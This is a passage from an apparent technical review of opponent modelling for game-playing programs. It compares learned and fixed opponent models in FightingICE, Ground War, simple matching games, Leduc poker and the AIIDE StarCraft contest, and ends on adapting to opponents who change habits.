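With LUD and ZEN, the learned models won by wide margins. With GARNET, the supervised and policy-gradient versions only broke even, and the Q-learning version lost almost two rounds in three. The Q-learning version had done slightly better than RHEA against the 2018 entries with GARNET, so a model's performance depends a lot on which opponent it is predicting. Tang and colleagues don't explain the Q-learning version's losses. One possible cause is that Q-learning leaves random starting values on moves the opponent never tries, which could make the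 planner prepare for the wrong moves.

The random model beat having no model with all three characters, including ZEN, with which it had done badly against the 2018 entries. Being a little more careful may be enough to beat a rival that plans as if its opponent stands still.

Each version also fought a copy of itself. Tang and colleagues report that the supervised and policy-gradient versions settled faster and more steadily at an even win rate, which they interpret as faster convergence to equilibrium. This is weak evidence because two copies of the same program have equal chances, so their running average win rate tends towards 50% however they play. A program can also break even against a copy without being at equilibrium. In the attack-guard-throw game, two players who always throw break even, though constant attacking would beat either of them.

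### The same networks in a tree search

Thunder's victory in 2018 made it a natural place to try the networks on a different planner. Tang and colleagues added the supervised and policy-gradient models to it and played the results against RHEAOM. The table shows how often RHEAOM won:

| Rival | RHEAOM-SL, LUD | RHEAOM-PG, LUD | RHEAOM-PG, GARNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunder | 83.6% | 89.3% | 89.8% |
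| Thunder with the SL model | 68.4% | 69.6% | 81.1% |
| Thunder with the PG model | 55.6% | 60.3% | 79.1% |

With the character LUD, Thunder won about 11% of rounds against RHEAOM-PG without an opponent model and 40% with the policy-gradient model. The opponent models helped with all three characters. With ZEN, Thunder using the policy-gradient model did slightly better than RHEAOM.

This result is some of the strongest evidence for the models, because Tang and colleagues built them for a different planner and only the opponent's simulated behaviour changed. However, the modified Thunder fought only RHEAOM. A model might learn RHEAOM's habits more easily than those of the other 2018 entries. If so, the gain would be smaller against other opponents.

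### In competition

Tang and colleagues entered the policy-gradient version in the 2019 competition under the name RHEAPI. It finished second of ten with 122 points, behind ReiwaThunder with 133 and ahead of Toothless with 91. ReiwaThunder was a new version of Thunder that replaced tree search with minimax and a set of hand-written rules for each character.

According to Ritsumeikan University's *Rules of the game*, the contest has two leagues for each of the three characters. In the Standard league, the entries all fight one another, and in the Speedrunning league, they race to beat the sample tree-search fighter. Each league awards Formula 1 points, with 25 for first place, 18 for second, 15 for third and so on. If the 2019 contest used this system and no places were tied, the two totals mean that RHEAPI must have come first in two leagues and second in the other four, while ReiwaThunder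 came first in four, second in one and third in one.

That agrees with Tang and colleagues' account, in which RHEAPI beat ReiwaThunder with LUD. The organisers don't publish LUD's move data in advance, so nobody can write detailed rules for that character. The missing data matters less to a program that searches and learns than to one that relies on its author's knowledge. In the Standard league RHEAPI also won by the largest margins in hit points and in the shortest time. In the Speedrunning league ReiwaThunder was faster except with LUD, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its hand-written knowledge of a familiar opponent.

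A competition shows that the whole program works under match conditions, including the time limit and three-round games against unfamiliar opponents. This partly offsets the doubt about the 200-round tests. A competition can't isolate the effect of the opponent model, because the entries also differ in other ways.

The team won the next year. Ritsumeikan University's page on the 2020 results lists ERHEA_PI, by Zhentao Tang, Rongqin Liang and Mengchen Zhao, ahead of TeraThunder. Judging by their names, both seem to be new versions of the 2019 leaders. We can't tell from the contest whether the improvement came from the opponent model or something else.

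In 2021 the approach lost its lead. The top two entries on Ritsumeikan University's results page, BlackMamba and WinOrGoHome, came from the games company NetEase. Both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy over many practice games and limits how far each update can change it. Another Thunder came third. A program that combined RHEA with PPO did not reach the top three. At least that year, long training before the contest beat a model that learns during it. The two methods could be combined, but nobody has published a version of BlackMamba with an opponent model added.

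Later contests can't settle whether the prediction improves play. Nimpattanavong, Khan and colleagues (2023) explain in *The 2nd DareFightingICE Competition* that the AI track of DareFightingICE, the successor to FightingICE, is for "blind" fighters, which play by sound. Ritsumeikan University's page lists the track's 2025 winner as Pythunder, by Eita Aoki, who also wrote TeraThunder and Thunder2021.

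### Predicting better, winning less

Policy gradient had the highest average against the 2018 entries with all three characters, although the supervised model predicted the opponent's actions more accurately. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the rare, damaging moves that the supervised model missed.

Against the 2018 entries, policy gradient led supervised learning by 2.0 points with GARNET, 1.9 with LUD and 3.3 with ZEN. When the two versions fought each other, policy gradient won 53.8% (±4) with GARNET, 52.0% (±3) with LUD and 59.4% (±3) with ZEN. Only the ZEN result is clearly better than even. Policy gradient came out ahead with all three characters, which is some evidence in its favour, but the evidence that the less accurate model plays better comes mostly from ZEN.

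Tang and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so the comparison is incomplete. If the supervised model was right 30% of the time and the policy-gradient model 28%, the result would need little explanation. If the figures were 50% and 10%, we could learn a lot from it about what a planner needs from a prediction.

Speed of learning could also explain some of the difference. Against UtalFighter, the two reinforcement learning versions built up a larger lead in hit points early in the run, while the supervised version improved steadily. A model that reached 80% accuracy after 150 rounds would be no use in a three-round match if it had learned nothing by the second round.

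Alternatively, policy gradient may learn something that isn't specific to the opponent. It favours moves that did damage, and many of those are good moves for any player. Planning against a simulated opponent who plays sensibly might therefore improve play regardless of who the real opponent is. To test this, researchers could train the model on Thunder's moves and then use it, without further training, against KotlinTestAgent. If it did as well as a model trained on KotlinTestAgent, the benefit would come from simulating a competent opponent, and learning during the match would add little.

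### A strategy game where no model did best

*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020), by James Goodman and Simon Lucas, varied the accuracy of the opponent model directly. In Ground War, they gave the planner 100 variants of a script as opponent models, one for each pairing of ten attack thresholds with ten retreat thresholds. The planner played 2,000 games on random maps with each variant, so the standard error of each result is about 1.1 percentage points.

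The retreat threshold made no significant difference, so only errors in the attack threshold mattered. Monte Carlo tree search played better with every variant of the opponent model, but RHEA played better only when the model's attack threshold was nearly right.

Goodman and Lucas then held the model fixed and varied the real opponent. The pattern was the same, except that any model helped RHEA against opponents based on a script that could only attack and withdraw. They suggest that an opponent with fewer kinds of action can deviate from the planner's predictions in fewer ways.

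In their tournaments RHEA won 57.0% of games with no model and at most 53.9% with one of the scripts. Those averages pool two kinds of opponent, the six scripts and the other versions of the same planner. Separating them, by averaging the results that the paper lists for each pairing, changes the picture:

| Planner and its assumption | Against the six scripts | Against other versions of the planner |
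|---|---|---|
| RHEA, no model | 59.3% | 55.8% |
| RHEA, random | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| RHEA, a fixed script | 55.5–58.6% | 47.0–49.8% |
| MCTS, no model | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| MCTS, random | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| MCTS, a fixed script | 56.4–56.9% | 46.2–47.2% |
| MCTS, a second search tree | 53.0% | 56.8% |

Each average covers 3,000 games, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Against scripted opponents, RHEA did about as well when it assumed one of the best fixed scripts as when it used no opponent model. Nearly all the advantage of using no model came from games against other planners, which don't behave like any of the scripts. MCTS did best against scripted opponents when it assumed a script, even a wrong one, and best against other planners when it searched for their moves with a second tree.

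A tournament's ranking of opponent models depends on which agents are in it. If Goodman and Lucas had entered only scripted agents, they would have found that opponent models did not harm RHEA and helped MCTS.

The tournament also gives an idea of how much a perfect model could help, which the FightingICE tests do not. For five of the six scripts, one version of RHEA used exactly that script as its model. On average, it beat the script 2.3 percentage points more often than RHEA with no model did, with gains of up to 3.8 points and one loss of 0.2. A correct model raised MCTS's win rate by 10 points against one script and 7 against another, but lowered it slightly against two others, for an average gain of about 3 points. In Ground War, then, even perfect knowledge of the opponent's policy often helped little, and these figures don't account for the computing time the model takes, since every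 version had the same 50 iterations.

Wrongly modelling other planners as a fixed script lowered RHEA's results against them by 6 to 9 points. Goodman and Lucas cite a similar finding from the card game Spades. There, a correct model worked best and a wrong one could lead to heavy losses, while a blend of three candidate models was safer against an unknown opponent.

### Why the two studies disagree

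The difference between the games probably explains a good part of it. In both studies, "no model" means assuming that the opponent does nothing, which is a much better guess in Ground War. Armies there stay where they are until ordered to move, and three of the six scripts attack only with ten times the defender's strength. An opponent in FightingICE starts a new move every half second or so, and guarding has no value in the plans of a planner that ignores those moves.

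Another difference is that Tang and colleagues' networks learned from their current opponent, while the Ground War models were fixed before the game. The nearest thing to a fixed wrong model in FightingICE is the random one, and with ZEN it hurt RHEA badly, much as wrong scripts did in Ground War. On this reading, the studies mostly agree that RHEA gains from a model that fits the opponent and can lose a lot with one that doesn't. RHEAOM's training would then have kept its model close enough to the opponent to help. LUD doesn't fit this explanation well, since even random moves helped there.

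Both versions of RHEA used plans of up to four actions, so search length can't account for the difference between the games. The planners do differ in other ways. The Ground War version improved a single plan by changing it at random, while the FightingICE version kept seven plans and rewarded variety among them.

The two studies agree most closely on MCTS. Thunder improved with either learned model, and in Ground War tree search still worked with poor models.

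Researchers could test the explanations by swapping the models between the games. Giving RHEA a small network that learns each Ground War opponent from scratch would show whether learning makes it effective there. Using a set of fixed, slightly wrong scripts in FightingICE would show whether prediction errors really do less harm in that game. Both experiments would need to log how often each model predicted correctly, so that fixed and learned models could be compared at the same accuracy.

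FightingICE also needs a test in which the planner uses the opponent's true policy. UtalFighter's script would take little compute to run inside the planner, but the policy-gradient version already had a 97.1% win rate against it with ZEN, so there is almost no room for improvement. The scripted program that won the 2015 competition might be a better choice if its rules run fast enough.

### Scoring the forecast and the play separately

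*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) supplies much of what is missing from the fighting-game tests, using a far simpler game. In each of a match's 50 rounds, two players simultaneously choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if both choose the same action and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. The study tests language models against algorithms with known rules, so the researchers know the exact probability of each opponent move before it happens.

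Researchers can make three separate measurements. They record the score in live matches, and test the forecasts alone on recorded matches, where a prediction can't change what happens next. They also give the player information that is normally hidden and see whether it plays better. To evaluate the forecasts, they calculate the squared error against the true probability, and always include the error from always forecasting 50% for comparison. They calculate intervals by resampling whole matches, because the decisions within a match depend on one another.

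In this game, a more accurate forecast can easily lead to a worse choice. If the opponent will choose the first action with a probability of 55%, a seeker who forecasts 95% makes the right choice despite a squared error of 0.16, while one who forecasts 45% makes the wrong choice with an error of only 0.01.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, on examples of good choices against an algorithm that models how its opponent learns. As seeker, it had lost an average of 13.5 points over a 50-round match before this training and gained 2.3 afterwards. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. A version that also learned to write out the opponent's likely move improved in both roles too, but its forecasts remained poor. On six recorded matches, their squared error was 0.131, down from 0.168 before training but still far worse than the 0.052 that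 always predicting 50% would have given.

Xie and colleagues then trained the same language model directly on the opponent's probabilities. When the input included the opponent's type and settings, the error on 60 new matches fell from 0.081 to 0.010. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.059. On another set of matches, removing the information about the opponent raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. A program playing a stranger never has this information. Leaving it out of half the training examples reduced the error on inputs that lacked it by about a third, but made forecasts of the simplest learning opponent worse. Xie and colleagues have not yet tried these predictors in live matches.

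A test with GPT-5.4, a larger model from OpenAI, comes close to the comparison with the true policy. The opponents keep an estimate of what the other player will do next. When GPT-5.4 had to work out that estimate from the record of play, it chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions. When the researchers supplied the correct estimate, it did so in 52 of 54, and its forecasting error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Estimates shuffled between decisions led to much worse choices than correct ones, so the content of the estimates mattered. GPT-5.4 was therefore limited mainly by learning about the opponent rather than by using what it knew, although the 54 decisions came from only six matches and a very simple rule could turn the correct estimate into the right action.

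Asking GPT-5.4 for an explicit prediction before each move raised its score by 9 points a match as hider and by a statistically insignificant 1.7 as seeker. Asking Qwen2.5-32B for one lowered its score by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider, against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. Qwen's prompts and settings also differed between the conditions with and without the prediction, so the prediction may not explain the whole drop.

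The fighting-game equivalent would be to record a few hundred rounds by each 2018 entry, score all of Tang and colleagues' models on the same recordings, and compare those scores with the win rates. With 56 actions, the tests would also need to measure how much each wrong prediction hurts the player, as Xie and colleagues calculate for their two actions, so that failing to predict a projectile counts for more than failing to predict a jab.

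### When a prediction is worth having

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied when a prediction helps. Two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid and can see only the cells within two or five steps. The opponent model is a transformer that takes the opponent's movements as input and outputs a map of where the opponent is probably heading. It is trained on where opponents actually ended up. An agent trained by Q-learning receives the map as an extra input, and the baseline is the same agent without the map.

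They also introduced a test of whether the model helps during play or only during training. After training, they blanked out the predicted map and let the agent keep playing. The table shows the lead over the baseline, in pieces of food per game, for the settings in which the baseline trained well. The map has seven scattered pieces, so an even split is 3.5.

| Opponent | Short sight: with map | Short sight: map blanked | Long sight: with map | Long sight: map blanked |
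|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| New, also collects food | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| New, shadows the agent | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Blanking the map removed most of the advantage, so that advantage came from predicting the opponent during the game. In settings where the baseline trained poorly, the agent with the model kept a lead of 0.28 to 0.92 even with the map blanked, because the model had mainly made training more stable. Someone comparing only final scores would have attributed both gains to prediction. However, the agent was never trained with a blank map, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. RHEAOM avoids this ambiguity because its planner has no trained parts that could have come to depend on the model.

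Prediction helped little against the opponent that shadows the agent, because that opponent always targets the food nearest the agent and the agent already knows its own position. Prediction also helped little on a map with five pieces of food close together, where an agent that loses one piece has another nearby. Wherever the baseline trained well on that map, the agent with prediction led it by at most 0.13 against opponents that collect food.

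In fighting games, the opponent's target is always the player, but the player can't tell from the opponent's position whether it will attack, guard or throw, and can lose 120 hit points by guessing wrong.

Petran and Edelkamp trained only three copies of each agent per setting, and several differences are no larger than the variation between copies. They also left out one baseline agent whose training had collapsed, which favours the baseline in the affected comparisons.

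Some of the advantage went away when the baseline got a simple map of where the food and the opponent probably were. The lead against the training opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with long sight, and from 0.90 to 0.60 with short sight. Much of the apparent benefit of predicting intentions therefore came from keeping track of positions. In FightingICE, the agent similarly can't see the opponent's latest position because of the 15-frame delay, and Asayama and colleagues' straight-line method estimates it with very little computation. A planner with that estimate and no other opponent model would be a tougher baseline for RHEAOM than one that models the opponent as standing still.

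## The first round: predicting before there is data

In the first round of a match, RHEAOM plans against an untrained network, whose predictions are as arbitrary as those of the random opponent model. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the random model hurt RHEA badly with ZEN, so the untrained network may be a handicap there too. A program could leave the network switched off until the first break, but it would then play a third of a three-round match without predicting the opponent's actions.

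Counting programs also predict poorly at the start of a match. Yamamoto's fighter mostly crouched until it had seen enough attacks, and Kim and Kim used default lists from other programs to cover this early period. To predict well from the first move, a program needs knowledge from before the match, either about typical opponents or about the current one.

### A library of playing styles

Suppose a program for the attack-guard-throw game has models of two playing styles. A "rusher" attacks 60% of the time, guards 30% and throws 10%, while a "blocker" attacks 20%, guards 60% and throws 20%. The best reply to the rusher is to guard, which earns an average of 2 points per exchange, and the best reply to the blocker is to throw, which earns 4. Before the first move, the program assigns each style a probability of 50%.

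After every move, Bayes' rule then updates the odds that the opponent is a rusher by multiplying them by the move's probability under the rusher style divided by its probability under the other style. An attack is three times as likely from the rusher, so it triples the odds, while a guard or a throw is half as likely, so it halves them. If the opponent attacks twice, guards once and attacks again, the odds are 3 × 3 × ½ × 3 = 13.5 to 1, which makes the rusher about 93% likely.

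To predict the next move, the program averages the two styles using these weights and gets 57% attacks, 32% guards and 11% throws. Guarding then scores about +1.8 on average. The program would already choose to guard after the first attack, when the odds are only 3 to 1.

Counting would do almost as well here. With a starting count of one for each move, the same four records give 57/29/14. The library is more useful in a game with many situations, because each style predicts the opponent's moves in all of them. Four moves at long range then change the prediction for close range too, where a counting program has no records. With 40 actions and Kim and Kim's six situations, a counting program has to estimate more than 200 probabilities, while a program with two styles only has to learn which one it is facing. Against a true rusher, the two-style program would typically give that style a probability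 of 99% after about a dozen moves, or six seconds if the opponent starts a move every half second.

This works only if the opponent resembles one of the styles. Suppose the opponent attacks half the time, throws half the time and never guards. After five attacks and five throws, the program wrongly estimates an 88% probability that it faces a rusher, and further moves raise that estimate. It therefore guards and loses 2.5 points an exchange on average, when attacking would have gained 5.

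A simple protection is to add a third style that picks every move with equal probability. After the same ten moves, this style has 95% of the weight, and the program attacks. However, the program then takes longer to recognize opponents who do fit the library. After the four moves in the first example, the rusher would have 79% of the weight instead of 93%, though the program would still guard.

*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) describes a related method, Bayesian policy reuse, in which the library holds the program's own policies. The program knows how well each policy tends to score against each known kind of opponent. It compares its actual scores with these expectations to work out which kind it is facing, and aims to find the best policy in as few trials as possible. The evidence can be any signal related to performance, such as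 the reward for one step or the result of a whole game. The program does not need to recognise the opponent's moves, but if it uses only results, it has two pieces of evidence before the last round of a three-round match.

### What happens when the opponent is not in the library

In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) measured how much a library helps and how badly it can fail, using a negotiation game and Leduc poker. Leduc is a six-card poker game in which each player holds one private card and a shared card appears between the two rounds of betting. A player can face 468 distinguishable situations. Neither game is played in real time, and the opponents' strategies stayed fixed.

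Nguyen and colleagues' Leduc library has 48 strategies. One method uses Bayes' rule to find the single strategy that the opponent is playing. They also introduce two new methods. The first assumes that the opponent picks a strategy from the library for each hand, and estimates how often it picks each one. The second estimates the opponent's action probabilities directly, without the library, using only the situations that could have occurred in the hands seen so far.

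They scored each method by how much its best response loses compared with the perfect response to the real opponent. They divided that loss by the loss of a player who assumes that the opponent acts at random. A score of 0 is therefore perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than assuming random play. In the first test, all methods studied the same recorded hands:

| Method | Opponent plays one library strategy | Opponent mixes library strategies | Opponent is outside the library |
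|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, one strategy | Below 0.07 after 5 hands | Stays at 0.07–0.15 | About 1 or worse |
| Mixture of strategies | Below 0.07 after 47 hands | Below 0.07 after 47 hands | About 1 or worse |
| Direct estimation | Below 0.07 after thousands of hands | Below 0.07 after thousands of hands | 0.058 after 46,800 hands |

The Bayes method does worse against mixed opponents because it settles on a single strategy, a weakness that also appeared earlier in rock-paper-scissors. Direct estimation needed at least 4,680 hands to do as well as a suitable library did with 47.

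Nguyen and colleagues also tested the methods in 4,680 hands of live play, updating the models after each hand. Against opponents that the library could represent, the mixture method scored below 0.01 within 110 hands. Against opponents that it could not represent, direct estimation averaged 0.49, while the library methods and an older estimation method averaged between 1.6 and 3.9. A player who relied on the wrong library would have done better by assuming that the opponent acts at random.

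The outsiders were an unusually hard test because Nguyen and colleagues drew each outsider's action probabilities at random in every situation, so nothing learned in one situation applied to another. A human player or a competition program is likely to share some habits with known styles, so a library should lose less against a real unfamiliar opponent than it did here.

Direct estimation also did worse when the player explored by making a random move 10% of the time to reveal more of the opponent's strategy. Its average against outsiders worsened from 0.49 to 1.4. Exploration guarantees that the estimate is eventually right, but over 4,680 hands the player lost more from the random moves than it gained from the extra information, and a fighting game offers far fewer moves than that.

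Tang and colleagues' experiments could have supplied a library of opponent styles for FightingICE. They trained a network against each of five 2018 entries for 200 rounds, and a program could store each network's final weights as one style. The supervised networks would suit this better than the policy-gradient ones, because Bayes' rule requires the probability that each style would make the observed move, and policy gradient distorts those probabilities in favour of damaging moves. The networks have only a few thousand weights in total, so the program could update the odds of each style within a single frame.

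### Remembering earlier games

A program that meets the same opponents repeatedly can save what it learns. The StarCraft contest at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games and entertainment, was built around this. Its programs play full games of *StarCraft: Brood War*, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. AIIDE's *call for starcraft ai competition* announces the eighteenth edition for 2026.

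In the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, each program has one folder to read from and another to write to. A program can write notes during a game, but can't read them until every program has played every other on that map. The tournament software then copies each program's notes into its read folder. All programs get their new notes at the same time, so none benefits from meeting an opponent earlier than its rivals do. The read folder is empty in the first round of the tournament.

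Florian Richoux's program AIUR uses these folders to choose its opening, the plan for the first minutes of the game. The 2013 version had five openings, including an early rush and a quick expansion to a second base. According to Richoux's account in Churchill (2013), *2013 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition Report*, AIUR first tries each opening twice on each of three map sizes, which takes 30 games per opponent. It then chooses the successful openings more often, but keeps some randomness so that opponents can't predict its choice.

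That year each pair of programs played 200 games, which gave AIUR plenty of time to use what it had learned, and it climbed from sixth place to third. Skynet, which also learned openings, raised its win rate by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 to 40 rounds. AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015) reports that AIUR's overall win rate rose from 63% after 20 rounds to 73% after 90, which implies a win rate of about 76% over the last 70 rounds.

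*AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* breaks these games down by opponent and opening. These are three of the match-ups, each with 90 games:

| Opponent | Opening AIUR chose most | Games | Won | Games with other openings | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IceBot | Fast expansion | 58 | 98% | 32 | 50% |
| LetaBot | Rush | 56 | 96% | 34 | 32% |
| ZZZKBot | Defensive | 73 | 41% | 17 | 0% |

The results against LetaBot also show that a program that divides its records by situation can abandon a strategy on too little evidence. On maps with two or four starting positions, AIUR's rush won 54 of 55 games. On maps with three, AIUR tried the rush once, lost, and never used it again against LetaBot. AIUR won only a third of its games on those maps, compared with more than 80% on the others. The rush may have been bad there, but one game is not enough to tell.

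### Learning what wins

AIUR records which of its own openings won, but not what the opponent did. This is the implicit modelling described earlier, applied to whole games, and it can learn very slowly. ZZZKBot played the same rush in every game of the 2015 contest, yet AIUR still lost 17 games to it with other openings. A program that recorded the opponent's opening would have had the rush on record after one game. A strong human player, Djem5, sent a scout to ZZZKBot's base in their exhibition match, saw the rush coming and beat it easily.

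Prediction would have helped AIUR find its defensive opening sooner, but AIUR won only 41% of its games even with that opening.

A few StarCraft programs have tried to predict the opponent as well. According to Churchill, the 2012 entry BroodwarBotQ became more confident about each opponent's likely strategy as the tournament went on, and changed its own strategy accordingly. *AIIDE 2020*, a blog survey of the files written by that year's entries, found that 11 of the 13 programs stored something, usually their own opening and whether they won. At least five also recorded the opponent's strategy as far as they could recognise it. McRave's developer commented that his program labelled so many strategies "unknown" that the records were not yet much use for choosing its own strategy.

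In the same discussion, Jay Scott suggested using the saved games only to predict the opponent's play and letting the program work out its own response. This explicit approach would let a program respond to a familiar opponent with a plan it had never tried. A program that learns only from results must first lose some games with bad openings. The developer of Stardust, which won in 2020 without saving anything, said that an earlier program of his had suffered embarrassing losses while trying out openings that only work in special circumstances. He relied on precise play instead, and Stardust's win shows that good execution can matter more than knowing the opponent.

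Developers can also fill the notes before the contest, so that the folder isn't empty in the first round. In 2020, Microwave came with records for all 12 of its opponents, and BananaBrain with records for six. The blog post *AIIDE 2019 what Steamhammer learned* describes a program that started with prepared records and kept the last 100 games against each opponent, giving less weight to older ones. AIUR's *Releases* page lists a similar feature that lets a developer train the program against a chosen opponent before a tournament. In 2013, UAlbertaBot had a simpler rule, to use one particular rush against any program named "Skynet", and it won 113 of their 200 games.

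All of this assumes that the same opponent comes back, that the program can recognise it, and that the opponent hasn't learned anything new in the meantime. Learning from results alone also takes many games. AIUR's 30 trial games would be ten full matches in FightingICE. The opponent's moves provide far more information, because a single round has perhaps 120 of them. A fighting program that saved its opponent model under the opponent's name could therefore start a second match with what it had learned in the first.

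### Practising on many opponents beforehand

A developer who can't know the next opponent can train a program against many different ones, so that it learns to adapt. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (MBOM). They first trained the program's policy against 200 opponents, then used records of those games to train one network to predict the opponent's next action and another to act as a forward model. The policy receives the predicted action as an input.

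During play, MBOM adjusts the action predictor to the new opponent's moves. It also simulates how that opponent might improve. In the attack-guard-throw game, suppose the predictor expects a guard, so the program plans to throw. An opponent who anticipates the throw would attack, so MBOM adds a second model that predicts attacks. The program would guard against an attack, and an opponent who anticipates the guard would throw, so a third model predicts throws. MBOM then uses Bayes' rule to weight the models by how well they predicted the opponent's last few actions.

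Yu and colleagues tested MBOM on a game where two players move between three landmarks, and on a football game in which the program is a goalkeeper facing one shooter. Both simulators wait for each player's decision, so neither test had a real-time limit. The test lasted 100 episodes against each of 30 opponents of each type. The table shows the goalkeeper's win rate:

| Shooter | MBOM | Strongest rival method | No opponent model |
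|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a fixed policy | 59.5% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| Keeps learning | 51.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Keeps learning and predicts the goalkeeper | 64.2% | 31.1% | 25.8% |

Against fixed opponents, a version with only the ordinary predictor did about as well as full MBOM. The imagined improvements helped only against opponents who were also learning. So the predictor, already trained on 200 opponents, is the part that matters in the first round.

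These results are less convincing for short matches, for two reasons. Yu and colleagues took the fixed test opponents from the same ten training runs that produced the 200 practice opponents, so the test opponents were related to ones the program had already practised against. They also found that the weights did not always settle on the model they expected, and suggest that the few moves seen during play may not have been enough to correct the predictor.

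More recent programs use *in-context* methods, which give the network a record of the match so far as part of its input and keep its weights fixed during play. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) lists among the advantages that this approach needs no separate opponent model and no fitting during the game. The approach's main limit is the length of the record, since a longer one requires a larger network and more computation to train it.

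*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) combined this approach with explicit prediction. The program plays Leduc poker, which is not a real-time game either. It keeps running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises, both overall and in four narrower situations, such as after a raise. A transformer receives these counts with the cards and bets. One of its outputs predicts the opponent's next action, and another chooses the program's own.

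Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer in two phases against 50 opponents, which they made by distorting an equilibrium policy in different directions. In the first phase, StratFormer mostly plays the equilibrium policy while it learns to predict its opponents. In the second, it learns to play the best response to each one. The training still rewards it for staying close to equilibrium, but only against opponents who are hard to exploit.

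StratFormer then played 12 new opponents, with three trials of 3,000 hands each. It earned an average of 0.106 big blinds more per hand than an equilibrium player who received the same cards (a big blind is a standard betting unit in poker). Most of that average comes from a gain of 0.821 against the most reckless opponent, who raised far too often. The average gain against the other 11 opponents was about 0.04.

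StratFormer did better than the equilibrium player against eight of the 12 opponents. It lost 0.171 a hand against a mild version of an opponent who calls too often, apparently because it bluffed someone who seldom folds. It also lost 0.050 against the equilibrium policy itself. Caen and colleagues conclude that the program must learn the right reply to each habit as well as predict the opponent accurately. A planner with a forward model, like RHEAOM's, works out the reply by simulation, so it should be less prone to this mistake.

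Training on prediction still helped. When Caen and colleagues cut the weight of prediction training in the second phase to 40% of the original in a smaller test, the average gain fell to 0.061 and the result against equilibrium fell to −0.283.

These results don't show how StratFormer plays in its first few hands, because averages over 3,000 hands hide a slow start. The test opponents were new, but they came from the same method of distorting the equilibrium as the training opponents. Moving the program to a fighting game would require new counts, a substitute for the equilibrium policy, since nobody has an equilibrium policy for FightingICE, and a fast enough computer. By the standard formulas, StratFormer has more than 6 million weights, compared with about 1,000 in RHEAOM's network, although it needs only one query per decision.

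### Choosing a method

For a three-round match against a stranger, a library is the most practical choice if the developer can get recordings of likely opponents, such as earlier competition entries. The program can use it from the first move and keep updating the odds of each style during the match. The library should include a catch-all style for opponents who fit none of the others. If the catch-all has most of the weight at the end of round one, the program should switch to a model trained on its own records. If a known style fits well, the program can use the break to adjust that style's network to the new records, instead of training one from random weights.

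Saving records is worthwhile when a program meets the same opponents again. A program that saves the opponent's moves can benefit in its second match, while one that saves only results, as AIUR did, needs dozens of games. In a long tournament a program can save both, using the moves to predict the opponent and the results to check whether its replies win.

Practising against many opponents takes the most preparation and has the least evidence from real-time games to support it. It suits a developer who expects many short matches against unfamiliar opponents and can generate a wide range of realistic ones to train on. Fifty variations on one policy, or 200 players from ten training runs, may not include one that plays like the next opponent.

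If the developer knows nothing about the likely opponents, the program still has to assume something about how they will play in round one. Simulating random opponent moves helped RHEA with the character LUD but hurt it with ZEN, so the developer should test the possible assumptions for each character in advance.

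## Opponents who change their habits or set traps

A program can lose round three by relying on a model that was accurate in round one. The opponent may have changed habits, leaving the program's records out of date. Or the program may choose the same reply so consistently that the opponent can prepare a counter and gain an advantage.

### How much of the past to keep

Take the two styles from the library example, the rusher (60% attacks, 30% guards, 10% throws) and the blocker (20% attacks, 60% guards, 20% throws). Suppose an opponent makes 120 moves a round and switches from rushing to blocking after 150 moves, which is 30 moves into round two. Before the switch, the program should guard, which gains 2 points an exchange on average. Afterwards it should throw, which gains 4. If it keeps guarding, it loses 1 point an exchange, 5 points worse than throwing.

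If half of a record comes from rushing and half from blocking, it averages 40/45/15, and guarding and throwing both score +0.5 against that mixture. The program therefore changes its reply once the new habit makes up more than half the weight in its records. The table shows how long this takes if moves arrive in their average proportions, and how often each method would choose the wrong reply by chance against an opponent who never stopped rushing.

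| Records the program uses | Moves before it changes its reply | Wrong reply to a steady rusher |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 150 | Under 0.1% |
| The previous round only | 90 | Under 0.1% |
| The last 40 moves | 20 | About 3% |
| The last 10 moves | 5 | About 23% |
| Everything, with each record losing 5% of its weight per move | 14 | About 3% |

A program that keeps every move it has seen needs as many new moves as old ones to catch up, which leaves only 60 moves of the match. One that trains in each break on the previous round, as RHEAOM does, guards for the rest of round two and then starts round three with the right reply. But if the switch had come 30 moves before the end of round two, three quarters of the training data would have shown the opponent rushing, and the program would have guarded throughout round three. RHEAOM also carries its network's weights from one round to the next,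 so what it learned earlier fades only as fast as new training overwrites it.

A sliding window adapts within a round, but a short one makes luck look like a change of habit. Fading weights adapt a little faster for the same amount of noise. If each record loses 5% of its weight per move, the estimate is about as noisy as a tally of 39 records, but the reply changes after 14 moves, compared with 20 for a 40-move window. After 40 moves, the old habit still has 13% of the weight in the fading tally, while the window no longer includes it.

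A program can also keep all its records until the opponent's play seems to change. Fuchs and colleagues' imitation model works this way, relearning when it detects a change. A simple rule for the rusher would be to discard the old records whenever the last ten moves include two attacks or fewer. In most cases, that would catch the switch to blocking after about ten moves. If checked after every move, the rule would also raise a false alarm about once every 200 moves against a steady rusher, and each false alarm would erase all the program's data.

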